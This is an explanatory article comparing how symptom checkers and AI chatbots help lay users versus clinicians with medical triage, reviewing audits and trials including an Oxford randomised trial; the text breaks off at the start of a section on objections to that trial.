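# AI Advice for Experts and for the Public: Why the Same Tools Produce Different Outcomes

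## What does it mean for an AI advisor to work for experts but not for the public?

Patients and doctors can both ask AI systems health questions. Some of these systems score well when a researcher gives them a full description of a case and checks the answer. When a user describes the case instead, the score can change, and the change seems to depend on what the user already knows. Most of the research on this is medical, partly because medical cases often have an agreed right answer.

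The same sound advice can lead a doctor to order a scan and a patient to wait. Suppose a man of fifty has a swollen, aching calf two days after a long flight. Given those facts, an AI system replies that he may have strained a muscle, that a clot in a deep vein is also possible, and that somebody should examine the leg today. If his doctor reads the reply, she has probably thought of a clot already, and if she hasn't, the reminder is enough. She measures both calves, asks about earlier clots and recent surgery, and orders a scan. Now suppose the man reads the same reply at home on a Friday evening. He has strained that calf before, the reply mentions a strain, and he doesn't know that a clot can travel to the lungs, so he decides to see how the leg feels on Monday.

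The man is a lay user, someone with no professional training in the field he is asking about. A surgeon asking about a tax return is also a lay user. The doctor's case is expert-assisted use, in which a trained professional receives the AI's advice and decides what to do with it. Companies treat the two as separate markets. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November 2026, describes a product for healthcare organisations that is separate from the ChatGPT the public uses.

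Lay users get automated health advice mostly from symptom checkers and large language models (LLMs). A symptom checker is an app or website that asks a set of questions about symptoms and suggests possible causes, a level of care, or both. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language, and people usually use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT. A chatbot may ask questions too, but the user decides what to include in the opening description.

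Much of what lay users need from either tool is triage, or judging how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. The course of action they then choose, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, is called the disposition. The man with the sore calf can choose well without knowing the name of his condition, as long as he gets care that day. Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage is advice to seek more urgent care than it needs. Under-triage is more obviously dangerous, but over-triage costs people money, worries them, and fills emergency departments.

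Researchers usually test triage with vignettes, which are written cases with an agreed correct answer. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) describes a typical study. A team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 60 patient scenarios, from mild illness to emergencies, and three doctors used clinical guidelines to decide the right level of care for each. The team collected nearly 1,000 responses from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, while varying details such as the patient's gender, the presence of lab results and remarks from relatives. The system under-triaged 52% of the emergencies and, according to Digital Health, over-triaged 64.8% of the low-risk cases. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. That is a fair objection to any test in which researchers supply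 the cases, including those in which a model does well.

### How many people ask

Very large numbers of people ask ChatGPT about health. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) reports more than 300 million people a week doing so. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) reported over 230 million, but for "health and wellness" questions, so the two figures may not cover quite the same thing. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, also from January 2026, gives a daily count of more than 40 million worldwide, which Digital Health misreports as a count of US adults. All these figures are OpenAI's own counts of its traffic.

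Independent polls have measured US adults' use of AI for health. A May survey by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults use AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center, in which 34% said they ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use one to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use one to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is effectively a triage question. A March poll by KFF (2026) put that last figure at 16%.

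The newest users may also be the least practised. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC at the University of Chicago, found the biggest increases in use among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. But in a survey West Health ran with Gallup in late 2025, more than half of those who use AI for health said they turn to it before or after seeing a doctor (West Health, 2026).

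Kikuchi and colleagues report that 47% of chatbot health users find the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% find it somewhat helpful. But the man with the swollen calf might well have called his answer helpful too, so we can't tell from satisfaction whether people make better decisions without measuring the decisions themselves.

### Four measurements

A full comparison needs four quantities, ideally all measured on the same cases:

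- **The person alone:** how often people choose correctly without the AI, with separate figures for lay people and experts.
- **The model alone:** how often the AI is right when it receives the whole case directly, with no user in between.
- **The lay user with the model.**
- **The expert with the model.**

In a realistic comparison, lay people working without AI should be free to search the web. In its March poll, KFF found that 68% of adults had used a search engine to look for health information in the past year. If researchers forbid searching, they credit the AI with help that people could have found anyway.

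Two subtractions turn these quantities into something useful. The first gives the benefit to a group of users:

*uplift = accuracy with the AI − accuracy without the AI*

The other gives the shortfall between what the model can do and what its users achieve with it:

*lost accuracy = model-alone accuracy − accuracy of the person with the AI*

Uplift and lost accuracy add up to the model's accuracy alone minus the person's accuracy alone, because the person's accuracy with the AI cancels out. That difference is the advantage the model can offer this particular group. If a model is right on 90% of cases and lay people on 40%, the difference is 50 points. If the group rises from 40% to 60% with the chatbot, its uplift is 20 points and its lost accuracy is 30. The chatbot helped these people, but they missed most of its advantage.

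Uplift is negative when people do worse with the AI than without it. Lost accuracy is negative when the person and the model together do better than the model alone, which can happen when an expert catches some of the model's mistakes.

### A gap in results and a gap in uplift

Doctors who use an AI system will usually finish with better scores than lay people who use the same one. Taken alone, this says very little about the AI, because the doctors would have finished ahead without it. The difference in final scores has two parts:

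*gap in results = gap at the start + gap in uplift*

The starting gap is the experts' unaided accuracy minus the lay users' unaided accuracy. The uplift gap is the experts' uplift minus the lay users' uplift, and it is the relevant gap for judging whether the tool serves one group better than the other.

The three trials below are invented. In each of them the model alone is right on 90% of cases.

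| Invented trial | Group | Without AI | With AI | Uplift | Lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lay users | 40% | 60% | 20 | 30 |
| A | Doctors | 70% | 90% | 20 | 0 |
| B | Lay users | 40% | 45% | 5 | 45 |
| B | Doctors | 70% | 85% | 15 | 5 |
| C | Lay users | 40% | 65% | 25 | 25 |
| C | Doctors | 90% | 95% | 5 | −5 |

In trial A, the doctors start 30 points ahead of the lay users and both groups gain 20, so the AI did not cause the 30-point gap at the end. In trial C, the doctors also finish 30 points ahead, but they started 50 ahead, so the AI narrowed the gap. Someone who saw only the final scores would think A and C had the same result. Only trial B fits the complaint that AI works for experts and not for the public. The lay users gain almost nothing, the doctors gain 15 points, and the gap grows from 30 points to 40.

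The gains in trial C are hard to compare because its doctors were right on 90% of cases before they saw any advice, so they could gain at most 10 points, while the lay users could gain 60. The lay users gained five times as many points as the doctors, but the AI removed a slightly larger share of the doctors' errors (5 points of 10, or half) than of the lay users' (25 of 60, or about 42%). Points are the better measure of how many more patients end up in the right place, while the share of errors removed is perhaps a fairer measure of how well each group uses the advice. The choice of measure can change which group appears to benefit more. In trial A, both groups gained the same number of points, but the AI removed two thirds of the doctors' errors and only one third of the lay users'.

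Researchers can give doctors harder cases so that their scores have room to improve. This works well for a study of doctors, but their uplift is then measured on different cases from the lay users' uplift, so the difference between the two no longer means much. The same problem affects any comparison between a trial that recruited only clinicians and one that recruited only members of the public. The cleanest evidence on a gap in uplift comes from experiments that give both groups the same cases and the same advice.

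An accuracy figure also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Two groups can both choose the right disposition 60% of the time, while one group's errors send people to hospital needlessly and the other's leave people with emergencies at home.

### What a lay user has to do

A clinician can gain more than a lay user from the same advice, partly because the lay user has to report what matters, judge the answer, and act on it without the clinician's years of training in those tasks.

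Sometimes a lay user manages all of this. OpenAI's January report describes the case of Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, had suddenly lost vision. The family thought the cause was fatigue. Santoso entered the symptoms, the advice they had already received and the circumstances into ChatGPT, which warned of a possible hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, which confirmed the warning, and went to hospital. OpenAI chose this story to promote its product, so it can't be used to judge how often things go this well. The good outcome involved a full account from Santoso, a warning the family could check with a blood pressure monitor, and a hospital her mother could go to.

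**Reporting what matters** requires knowing which facts are relevant. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji says that clinicians learn to condense a patient's story into a standard format, and that LLMs do well when they receive a case in that form. In a randomised trial at Oxford, accuracy fell when members of the public consulted chatbots, and Ranji gives users' incomplete descriptions as one of the reasons. The man with the sore calf might ask only which stretches help a strain, without mentioning the swelling or the flight.

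The person typing may not be the patient. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that ChatGPT users in the United States sent more than 40 million messages a week in October about healthcare for someone else. These users have to report symptoms they can't feel. The software can take on some of this work. OpenAI lets people connect their medical records and says its newer models are better at asking for missing context. It also asks users to add missing details and mention changes, such as a medicine they have stopped taking. Medical records are unlikely to include some relevant details, such as a flight the patient took last week.

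**Judging the answer** means deciding how far to believe it. In its June report, KFF found that 56% of US adults feel confident that they can tell true from false health information from an AI chatbot, as do 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly. In 2024, KFF worded the question differently and found that 56% were *not* confident about telling true from false in chatbot information. Confidence is a poor measure of ability. A doctor can compare a suggestion with an examination and with hundreds of earlier patients, while a lay user often can judge little more than how plausible the text sounds. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes experiments with pictures of skin disease in which wrong AI explanations swayed laypeople far more than primary care doctors. OpenAI reasonably encourages users to verify important information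 and to discuss medical decisions with a healthcare provider, but for many questions this means that the lay user has to find an expert.

Acting on advice depends on means as well as understanding. A doctor who accepts that a clot is possible can order the scan. A patient at home has to find somebody who will see him, and OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. In KFF's March poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for doing so, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. These users may be unable to follow correct advice to see a doctor today. The same poll found that 58% of those who asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Some of the rest presumably had no need to, but the poll cannot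 separate them from people who needed care and went without it.

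## Do symptom checkers judge urgency better than the people who use them?

On average, symptom checkers don't judge urgency better than their users, although the best ones do. Researchers have been testing symptom checkers for longer than chatbots, so these studies are the oldest evidence on whether automated advice helps lay users decide where to go for care.

The man with the swollen calf picks his main complaint, and the symptom checker chooses each question based on his earlier answers. It may ask about swelling or a recent journey, so he doesn't have to know beforehand that these matter. Many checkers then apply fixed rules, some adapted from the protocols that nurses use on telephone helplines. Others calculate the probability of each condition, and some developers say only that their product uses AI. A few tools that researchers count as symptom checkers, such as Healthy Children,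 ask almost nothing and list advice for each complaint.

### How an audit works

To audit a checker, researchers enter vignettes into it as if they were the patient and compare its advice with the agreed answer. In the first large audit, published in 2015, Semigran and colleagues tested 23 checkers on 45 vignettes: 15 emergencies, 15 cases that needed a doctor but not an emergency department, and 15 that needed only self-care. Fifteen of the checkers gave triage advice, which was right 57% of the time, according to *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco, El-Osta and colleagues, 2023). The checkers that suggested diagnoses put the correct one first in 34% of cases. Physicians who later worked through the same vignettes did so in 72%.

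Triage scores for individual checkers ranged from 33% to 78%. iTriage scored lowest because it sent every patient to emergency care, so it caught every emergency but gave the wrong advice in all other cases.

*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022) repeated the audit five years later with 22 apps and the same 45 vignettes. Two physicians first added details that an app was likely to ask for, such as when the main complaint began. A research assistant with no clinical training then entered the cases, following set rules for ambiguous questions. Median triage accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 59.1% in 2015.

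The kinds of errors the apps made had changed more than their overall accuracy. Among apps that could recommend all three levels of care, correct advice on emergencies fell from 79% to 57%, while the share of self-care cases that the apps sent to emergency care fell from 18% to 3%. The newer apps were less cautious but no better at judging urgency. Part of the shift reflects turnover in the market, since the team could find only eight of the original 15 triage checkers, and five of those eight had improved their overall score.

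Better diagnosis didn't guarantee better triage either. In the 2020 audit, the median app listed the right diagnosis first in 45.5% of cases, up from 35.5%. Even when an app got the diagnosis right, its triage advice was wrong 38% of the time.

Two systematic reviews raised concerns about how accurately symptom checkers judge urgency. Wallace, Chan and colleagues examined ten studies in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (2022). Average triage accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 90.1%, and they warned that relying on checkers could put patients at risk. Riboli-Sasco and colleagues judged triage accuracy suboptimal in nine of the 13 studies that measured it.

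The 90.1% is hard to take at face value. Both reviews report it as the average for eight apps in a 2020 study by Gilbert and colleagues. But *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) gives the average accuracy in that study as 25.9%. One app, Symptomate, scores 97.8% in the 2023 review and 11.5% in the 2025 one. The reviewers probably extracted different measures. Gilbert and colleagues used six levels of urgency, which made exact matches hard to achieve. Researchers often call advice safe if it is at least as urgent as the case requires, and iTriage would have had a perfect score by that standard.

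### Ninety-one people and fifteen checkers

A checker that is right 57% of the time could still help people who are right 40% of the time. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues (2021) tested how well people do unaided by giving Semigran's 45 vignettes to 91 US adults with no professional medical background. They replaced technical terms with ordinary ones ("runny nose" for "rhinorrhea") and paid a bonus to anyone who matched the checkers' average. They took the checkers' answers from the 2015 audit.

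| Type of case | 91 laypeople, correct | 15 checkers, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| Needs a doctor, not an emergency | 68.4% | 58.5% |
| Self-care | 46.7% | 30.6% |
| All cases | 60.9% | 58.0% |

Checkers were clearly better at detecting emergencies, but they classed 24.7% of self-care cases as emergencies, compared with 4.1% for laypeople. Four of the 15 checkers never recommended self-care. Without those four, the checkers' overall average rises to 61.6%, still about the same as the laypeople's.

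Accuracy varied widely between individual checkers, though. The best, Harvard Medical School's Family Health Guide, got 80% of its cases right and beat every participant, but it was no longer online by the time the comparison appeared. Five checkers did better than most participants. Most of the others did worse, so the choice of app matters a great deal to users, who have no obvious way of telling a good one from a bad one.

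Within each level of urgency, the cases that people found hard were mostly not the ones that checkers found hard. In principle, a person with a checker could do better than either alone by deferring to it on the right cases, but this requires some sense of when one's own judgement is weak. Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2022), in *The Triage Capability of Laypersons*, went back to the same 91 people, who had also rated their certainty after each case. Their calibration, the match between their confidence and their accuracy, was poor. They were right 62.5% of the time when they felt certain and 52.9% of the time when they didn't. They had felt certain about 79% of their errors, and people who feel certain have little reason to consult a checker.

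The participants worked unaided, but a web search might not have helped them much. In the 2022 follow-up, Schmieding and colleagues cite an experiment in which most laypeople kept their first judgement after searching the internet, and those who changed it were as likely to make it worse as better.

The 2025 review by Kopka and colleagues compares laypeople, apps and LLMs across 19 studies. Accuracy ranged from 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople, from 57.8% to 76.0% for LLMs, and from 11.5% to 90.0% for individual apps. The LLM scores are a poor guide to current chatbots because they come from four studies of models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The LLMs were right on 94.1% of cases that needed a doctor but not an emergency department, and on only 10.8% of self-care cases. A system that told nearly everybody to see a doctor would produce similar figures. Laypeople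 got 35.6% of self-care cases right and apps 42.1%, though apps varied very widely. Kopka and colleagues conclude that people need more help deciding whether to seek care at all than where to seek it, and most of the tools are weakest at judging whether care is needed.

### What an audit leaves out

Most of these scores come from cases in which a clinician had already chosen the relevant facts, which is one of the things lay users find hard. Semigran's vignettes are one to three sentences long, and some come from teaching material for health professionals. The person who enters the case into the app is usually a researcher rather than a patient. The audits also end with the app's answer, and none of the 14 studies in the review by Riboli-Sasco and colleagues assessed whether users followed the advice.

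Some researchers have tried to make the cases more realistic. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, used cases from a website where people ask doctors for advice. They sampled at random from descriptions in which patients asked whether and where to seek care, and kept the patients' wording (Kopka and Feufel, 2024, *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*). They then asked 198 people in Germany with no medical training to judge 20 cases each. These people were right about 59% of the time, close to the 60.9% in the American study. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes a larger German project that draws on all contacts with the country's on-call medical service. Each vignette is weighted by the number of real contacts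 it represents, and the set deliberately includes rare emergencies. An auditor could use such weights to estimate how many actual callers an app would misdirect.

A few studies have let patients enter their own symptoms. In a Canadian study by Chan and colleagues, which Riboli-Sasco and colleagues summarise, 581 patients in an emergency department and in primary care entered their symptoms into a checker. The checker recommended the right level of care for 73% of them, while the patients' own decisions were right 58% of the time. By the study's estimates, following the app's advice could have cut hospital visits by 55%, but could also have led to potentially harmful delays for 2% to 3% of patients.

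*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent score, from Sweden. The researchers wrote 69 vignettes based on cases in which telephone triage had gone wrong and the healthcare provider had reported the error to the national inspectorate. Seven physicians entered each vignette into a checker that most Swedish regions use. The checker chose the correct urgency in 91% of the analysed trials and gave advice at least as urgent as necessary in 94%.

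This result is encouraging but narrower than it sounds. Three of the authors set the correct answers using Sweden's national triage guidelines, and the checker's rules are based on the same guidelines, so the test mostly measured how closely the software follows them. No case called for self-care, and nearly three quarters belonged in the most urgent category, where over-triage is impossible. The team also left out very atypical cases. The authors' affiliations include Platform24 Healthcare, a Stockholm company.

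The physicians' trouble entering the cases may be the more useful finding. The team discarded 93 of the 483 trials. In 35 of them, the vignette was too vague. One described a young woman with a cough and a heavy chest but didn't mention whether she was breathless at rest or only when walking, which determined the right urgency. In the other 58, a physician had left out a symptom or added one. For a vignette about a woman with a painful, swollen arm after gallbladder surgery, the physician also reported sudden weakness in the arm, and the checker raised the urgency from within a few hours to immediate. If physicians make such mistakes while reading from a written case, patients describing their own symptoms will presumably make more.

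### Showing the advice to users

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, measured how seeing the advice affects people's decisions. In March 2024 they recruited 600 people living in Germany, none of them medical professionals. Each person read one of 27 cases from the set of real patients' descriptions and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. Half then saw a results page from Ada, a symptom checker that had done well in earlier audits, and half saw an answer from ChatGPT, before everyone chose again.

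Accuracy rose 11.3 points in the Ada group, from 53.2% to 64.5%, but barely changed in the ChatGPT group, from 54.8% to 54.2%. The ChatGPT group also works as a rough control, since its members had the same chance to reconsider and didn't improve.

The researchers ran both systems for the participants. They entered the symptoms into Ada three times independently and used the majority result, and they gave ChatGPT the full case with a standard question. Participants therefore couldn't leave out symptoms, as users did in the Oxford trial of chatbots, so any loss of accuracy came from how they judged the answer. In an earlier test, Ada had solved 19 of these 27 cases (70%), so people who read its advice were about six percentage points less accurate than the app.

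The published percentages and group sizes imply the following numbers of correct answers:

| Type of case | Ada, before → after | ChatGPT, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 14 → 18 (of 22) | 15 → 20 (of 22) |
| Needs a doctor, not an emergency | 130 → 131 (of 157) | 129 → 132 (of 154) |
| Self-care | 16 → 45 (of 122) | 20 → 10 (of 123) |
| All cases | 160 → 194 (of 301) | 164 → 162 (of 299) |

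Of the 34 additional correct answers in Ada's group, 29 were on self-care cases, where people now realised that the patient could stay at home. People who read ChatGPT's advice did slightly better than before on the other two kinds of case, but their number of correct answers on self-care cases halved, which cancelled those gains.

The most likely reason is the content of the advice. LLMs in the 2025 review hardly ever recommended self-care, and the more recent audit of ChatGPT Health found that it rated most low-risk cases as more urgent than they were. The way people changed their minds in the trial fits this explanation. In the ChatGPT group, 39 people moved to a more urgent choice and 11 to a less urgent one. In the Ada group, 32 moved up and 48 down. Laypeople already send too many minor cases to a doctor, so advice that errs in the same direction can't correct them.

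Presentation may have mattered as well. Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people, mostly from their own networks, who used one of the two systems directly. Some liked that Ada gave a number for each possibility, such as 4 people out of 100. Some found ChatGPT's answers generic. One participant who had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent became confused because ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. People who couldn't reconcile the advice with what they already believed tended to choose more urgent care to be safe. The trial can't separate the effects of presentation from those of content, because the two systems differed in both.

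The overall result also depends on the mix of cases. About four in ten participants saw a self-care case and only 7% saw an emergency. If the three kinds of case had counted equally, as they do in Semigran's set, the ChatGPT group would have gained about 5 points and the Ada group about 14. This calculation is rough, because only 22 people per group saw an emergency and neither group's change on those cases was statistically significant. The trial's mix is probably closer to what people ask about, but on emergencies, where mistakes are most dangerous, the trial gives no reason to prefer Ada to ChatGPT.

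### What patients did afterwards

Participants in the trial made their choices on a screen, for somebody else's symptoms, but *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) reports ESSENCE, a study of real patients at CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. Adults who opened Ada through CUF's app said what care they planned to seek, answered Ada's questions, read its report and stated their plan again. The app showed them buttons for next steps, such as booking a video consultation, only after they had done this. The researchers checked CUF's records for the next 14 days and emailed people who had no visit on record. Three senior physicians, who didn't know what Ada had advised or what the patient had planned, judged which level of care each visit had needed.

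After reading the report, a third of participants revised their plan, and the share who were unsure what to do fell from 12.6% to 5.0%. But among the 363 patients whose plans were rated both before and after, the share with appropriate plans rose only from 30.0% to 35.3%. The care patients went on to seek was much more often appropriate, with 64.4% of those who had a rated visit outside the emergency department going to the right level of care.

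Ada's advice on urgency was right in 77% of the rated cases, while patients' plans seem to have been right more than 40 percentage points less often, even though they had just read that advice. Much of this gap probably has little to do with urgency. Ada's levels of care don't include a specialist, but 57% of participants still planned to see one after reading the report, perhaps often when a general practitioner would have been enough. Among patients whose behaviour is known, specialist care made up 49.7% of plans but 29.8% of actual choices, and primary care made up 16.3% of plans but 42.1% of choices.

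Most of the improvement therefore came after the booking buttons appeared. A same-day appointment with a general practitioner may have been easier to get than one with a specialist, and some patients will have felt better or worse by then. Cotte and colleagues have no record of which buttons people pressed, and they credit the change to the whole service rather than to Ada's assessment alone.

The paper's discussion describes emergency visits as reduced, but its figures show a rise, from 13.4% of patients' plans to 21.2% of their actual choices. The rise may not be a bad outcome, since the physicians judged 72% of the emergency visits appropriate, and more than half of the appropriate ones were by patients who hadn't originally planned to go.

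Ada Health, which makes the tool, has an interest in these results. It designed the follow-up options with CUF and hosts the paper on its website, although the German research ministry funded the study. CUF invited almost 34,000 users and enrolled 1,470, all of whom had agreed to share their report with a CUF doctor, which favours people who already meant to see one. The researchers never learned what 749 of the participants did, and they couldn't rate the choices of the 50 who stayed at home. The study had no comparison group, such as patients who received the booking buttons without the assessment, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from Ada's advice and how much from an easy appointment.

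## Do people make better medical decisions with a chatbot?

Unlike the Portuguese study of Ada, a randomised trial at the University of Oxford had a comparison group. Bean, Payne and colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people who used their usual sources, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong. The chatbots did much better when the researchers gave them the cases directly, and the saved conversations help explain the difference.

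### How the Oxford trial worked

The trial ran from August to October 2024. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced each group to resemble the national population. Each person worked through up to two of ten written scenarios for £2.25.

Participants had to imagine that they were the patient in each scenario. In one, a 20-year-old engineering student is at the cinema with friends on a Friday night when he suddenly gets a very severe headache. Others involved gallstones, pneumonia, a clot in the lung and a common cold. Each scenario also described the patient's daily life and medical history, including details unrelated to the problem, so participants had to work out what was relevant.

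The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. These participants didn't know which model they were using. They had to consult it at least once per scenario and could send as many messages as they liked. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. The team collected 600 responses from each group.

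Everyone said which health service they needed, choosing from self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice.

Three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the best disposition, and a participant's choice had to match theirs exactly to count as correct. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the team combined their lists. A participant was right if they named at least one condition on the combined list. The scoring did not penalize wrong guesses, but participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so few can have gained much by guessing widely.

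### From the full case to the user's answer

Bean and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on its own by giving it the text of every scenario 60 times and asking it the participants' two questions separately. They also searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage. The control group's 47% comes from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

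| Group | Model alone | Mentioned in the conversation | In the user's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |
| Usual sources | – | – | 47% |

The models averaged 94.9% accuracy alone, at least 60 points higher than people who used them. About 26 of those points were lost because the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations. At least another 34 were lost between the conversation and the person's final answer, so more of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

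People who used a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, who used their usual sources. The gap was about 12 percentage points or more. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

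A participant who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would easily have beaten the control group, but that list would have been of little use to a patient. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants named, 38.7% were on the doctors' list, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

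A model that did well on its own did not necessarily do well in conversation. Llama 3 scored highest when given the full case and Command R+ scored lowest, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with real people. Its users still named the fewest relevant conditions of any group, although the difference from Llama 3's users was small enough to be due to chance.

The scoring may exaggerate the fall from 95%. Any match counted, and a chatbot asked for all relevant conditions can easily list more than a person would bother to type. Participants were also asked to explain their choice of care, which isn't quite the same as listing every diagnosis they had considered. Neither point explains why the control group did better, since it answered the same question under the same rules.

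### Choosing where to go

In each chatbot group, participants chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, and no group differed significantly from the control group. Across all four groups the figure was 43.0%, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options. People in the German trial of Ada and ChatGPT scored higher, but they had only three options. The Oxford study counted participants as wrong if they chose the emergency department when the doctors had chosen an ambulance.

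The models could have helped much less with these decisions than with identifying conditions. Given the full case, they were right 56.3% of the time on average (64.7% for GPT-4o, 55.5% for Command R+ and 48.8% for Llama 3). Someone who followed Llama 3's advice perfectly would have gained only about five percentage points, and the difference in accuracy between Llama 3 alone and its users wasn't statistically significant.

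People using GPT-4o scored at least 20 points lower than the model alone and no better than the controls. Bean and colleagues traced medical conditions through the conversations but not advice on urgency, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o gave real users worse advice or whether they disregarded good advice.

The trial found no significant difference, but it could have missed a modest benefit or harm from the chatbots. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is nearly six percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because most people gave two responses and all the responses were to the same ten scenarios.

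All four groups in the Oxford trial tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were. Most errors in the German trial were overestimates, probably because so many of its cases were minor, while the Oxford scenarios included a brain bleed and a clot in the lung. GPT-4o's users chose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the researchers didn't consider the difference significant. The Oxford trial gives little support to the worry that cautious chatbots will send too many people to emergency departments, at least for these models.

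The control group knew more about what might be wrong but still chose no better. Similarly, symptom checkers often misjudged the urgency of cases they had diagnosed correctly. Knowing the name of a condition isn't enough to choose well, because a patient also has to know how dangerous it is, how quickly it can get worse and which service treats it.

Bean and colleagues go further in a summary on their project page, writing that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The result on conditions supports the claim about searches, but the result on dispositions doesn't, because the groups did equally well. The trial didn't test the claim about people's own judgment, because no group relied on that alone.

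### What people typed and what came back

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one chosen at random for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed to identify the condition. The user mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those 16, either in reply to a question or unprompted, but never did in the other nine.

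One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted an hour, but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion. The participant had the missing details on screen, in the scenario, but didn't realise that they mattered. A patient with real gallstones would know where it hurt, but might be no more likely to mention it.

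The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, says that user error seemed to cause about half of the mistakes. The count of 16 in 30 doesn't show that, because it covers every conversation that opened with an incomplete message, and some of those may have ended well.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, a model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In one conversation, a model gave a British user part of an American phone number and also recommended calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line.

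The student with the headache has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. Two participants described this case to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a stiff neck and discomfort in the light. One called the pain a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. The other said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and asked what to do, and GPT-4o told them to seek emergency care.

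Bean and colleagues present the pair as evidence that small changes in wording can reverse a model's advice, but a doctor would notice a difference between the messages. A very severe headache that starts suddenly is a classic sign of this kind of bleed, and only the second participant said that it had started suddenly. GPT-4o arguably responded to the right clue. Its first answer was still bad, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, a possibility included in its second answer. A doctor who heard the first description would have asked when the headache began. GPT-4o reassured the user without asking, and a lay user has no particular reason to know that "suddenly" is the important word.

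How people used the chatbot mattered too. Several mostly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which narrowed the answers they could get. Two seem to have treated the chatbot's tone as evidence, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another apparently held back some symptoms to test the model's suggestions against them later. Someone with the kidney stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

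Thirty conversations out of about 1,800 are enough to show what kinds of failure occur, but too few to show how often each one does. The figures for relevant conditions cover all the conversations, so they are stronger evidence that users both left out information and chose badly among the suggestions.

People who used GPT-4o were more likely than the controls to say they would recommend LLMs to friends or family for medical purposes, although they made no better decisions and named fewer relevant conditions.

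### Objections to the trial

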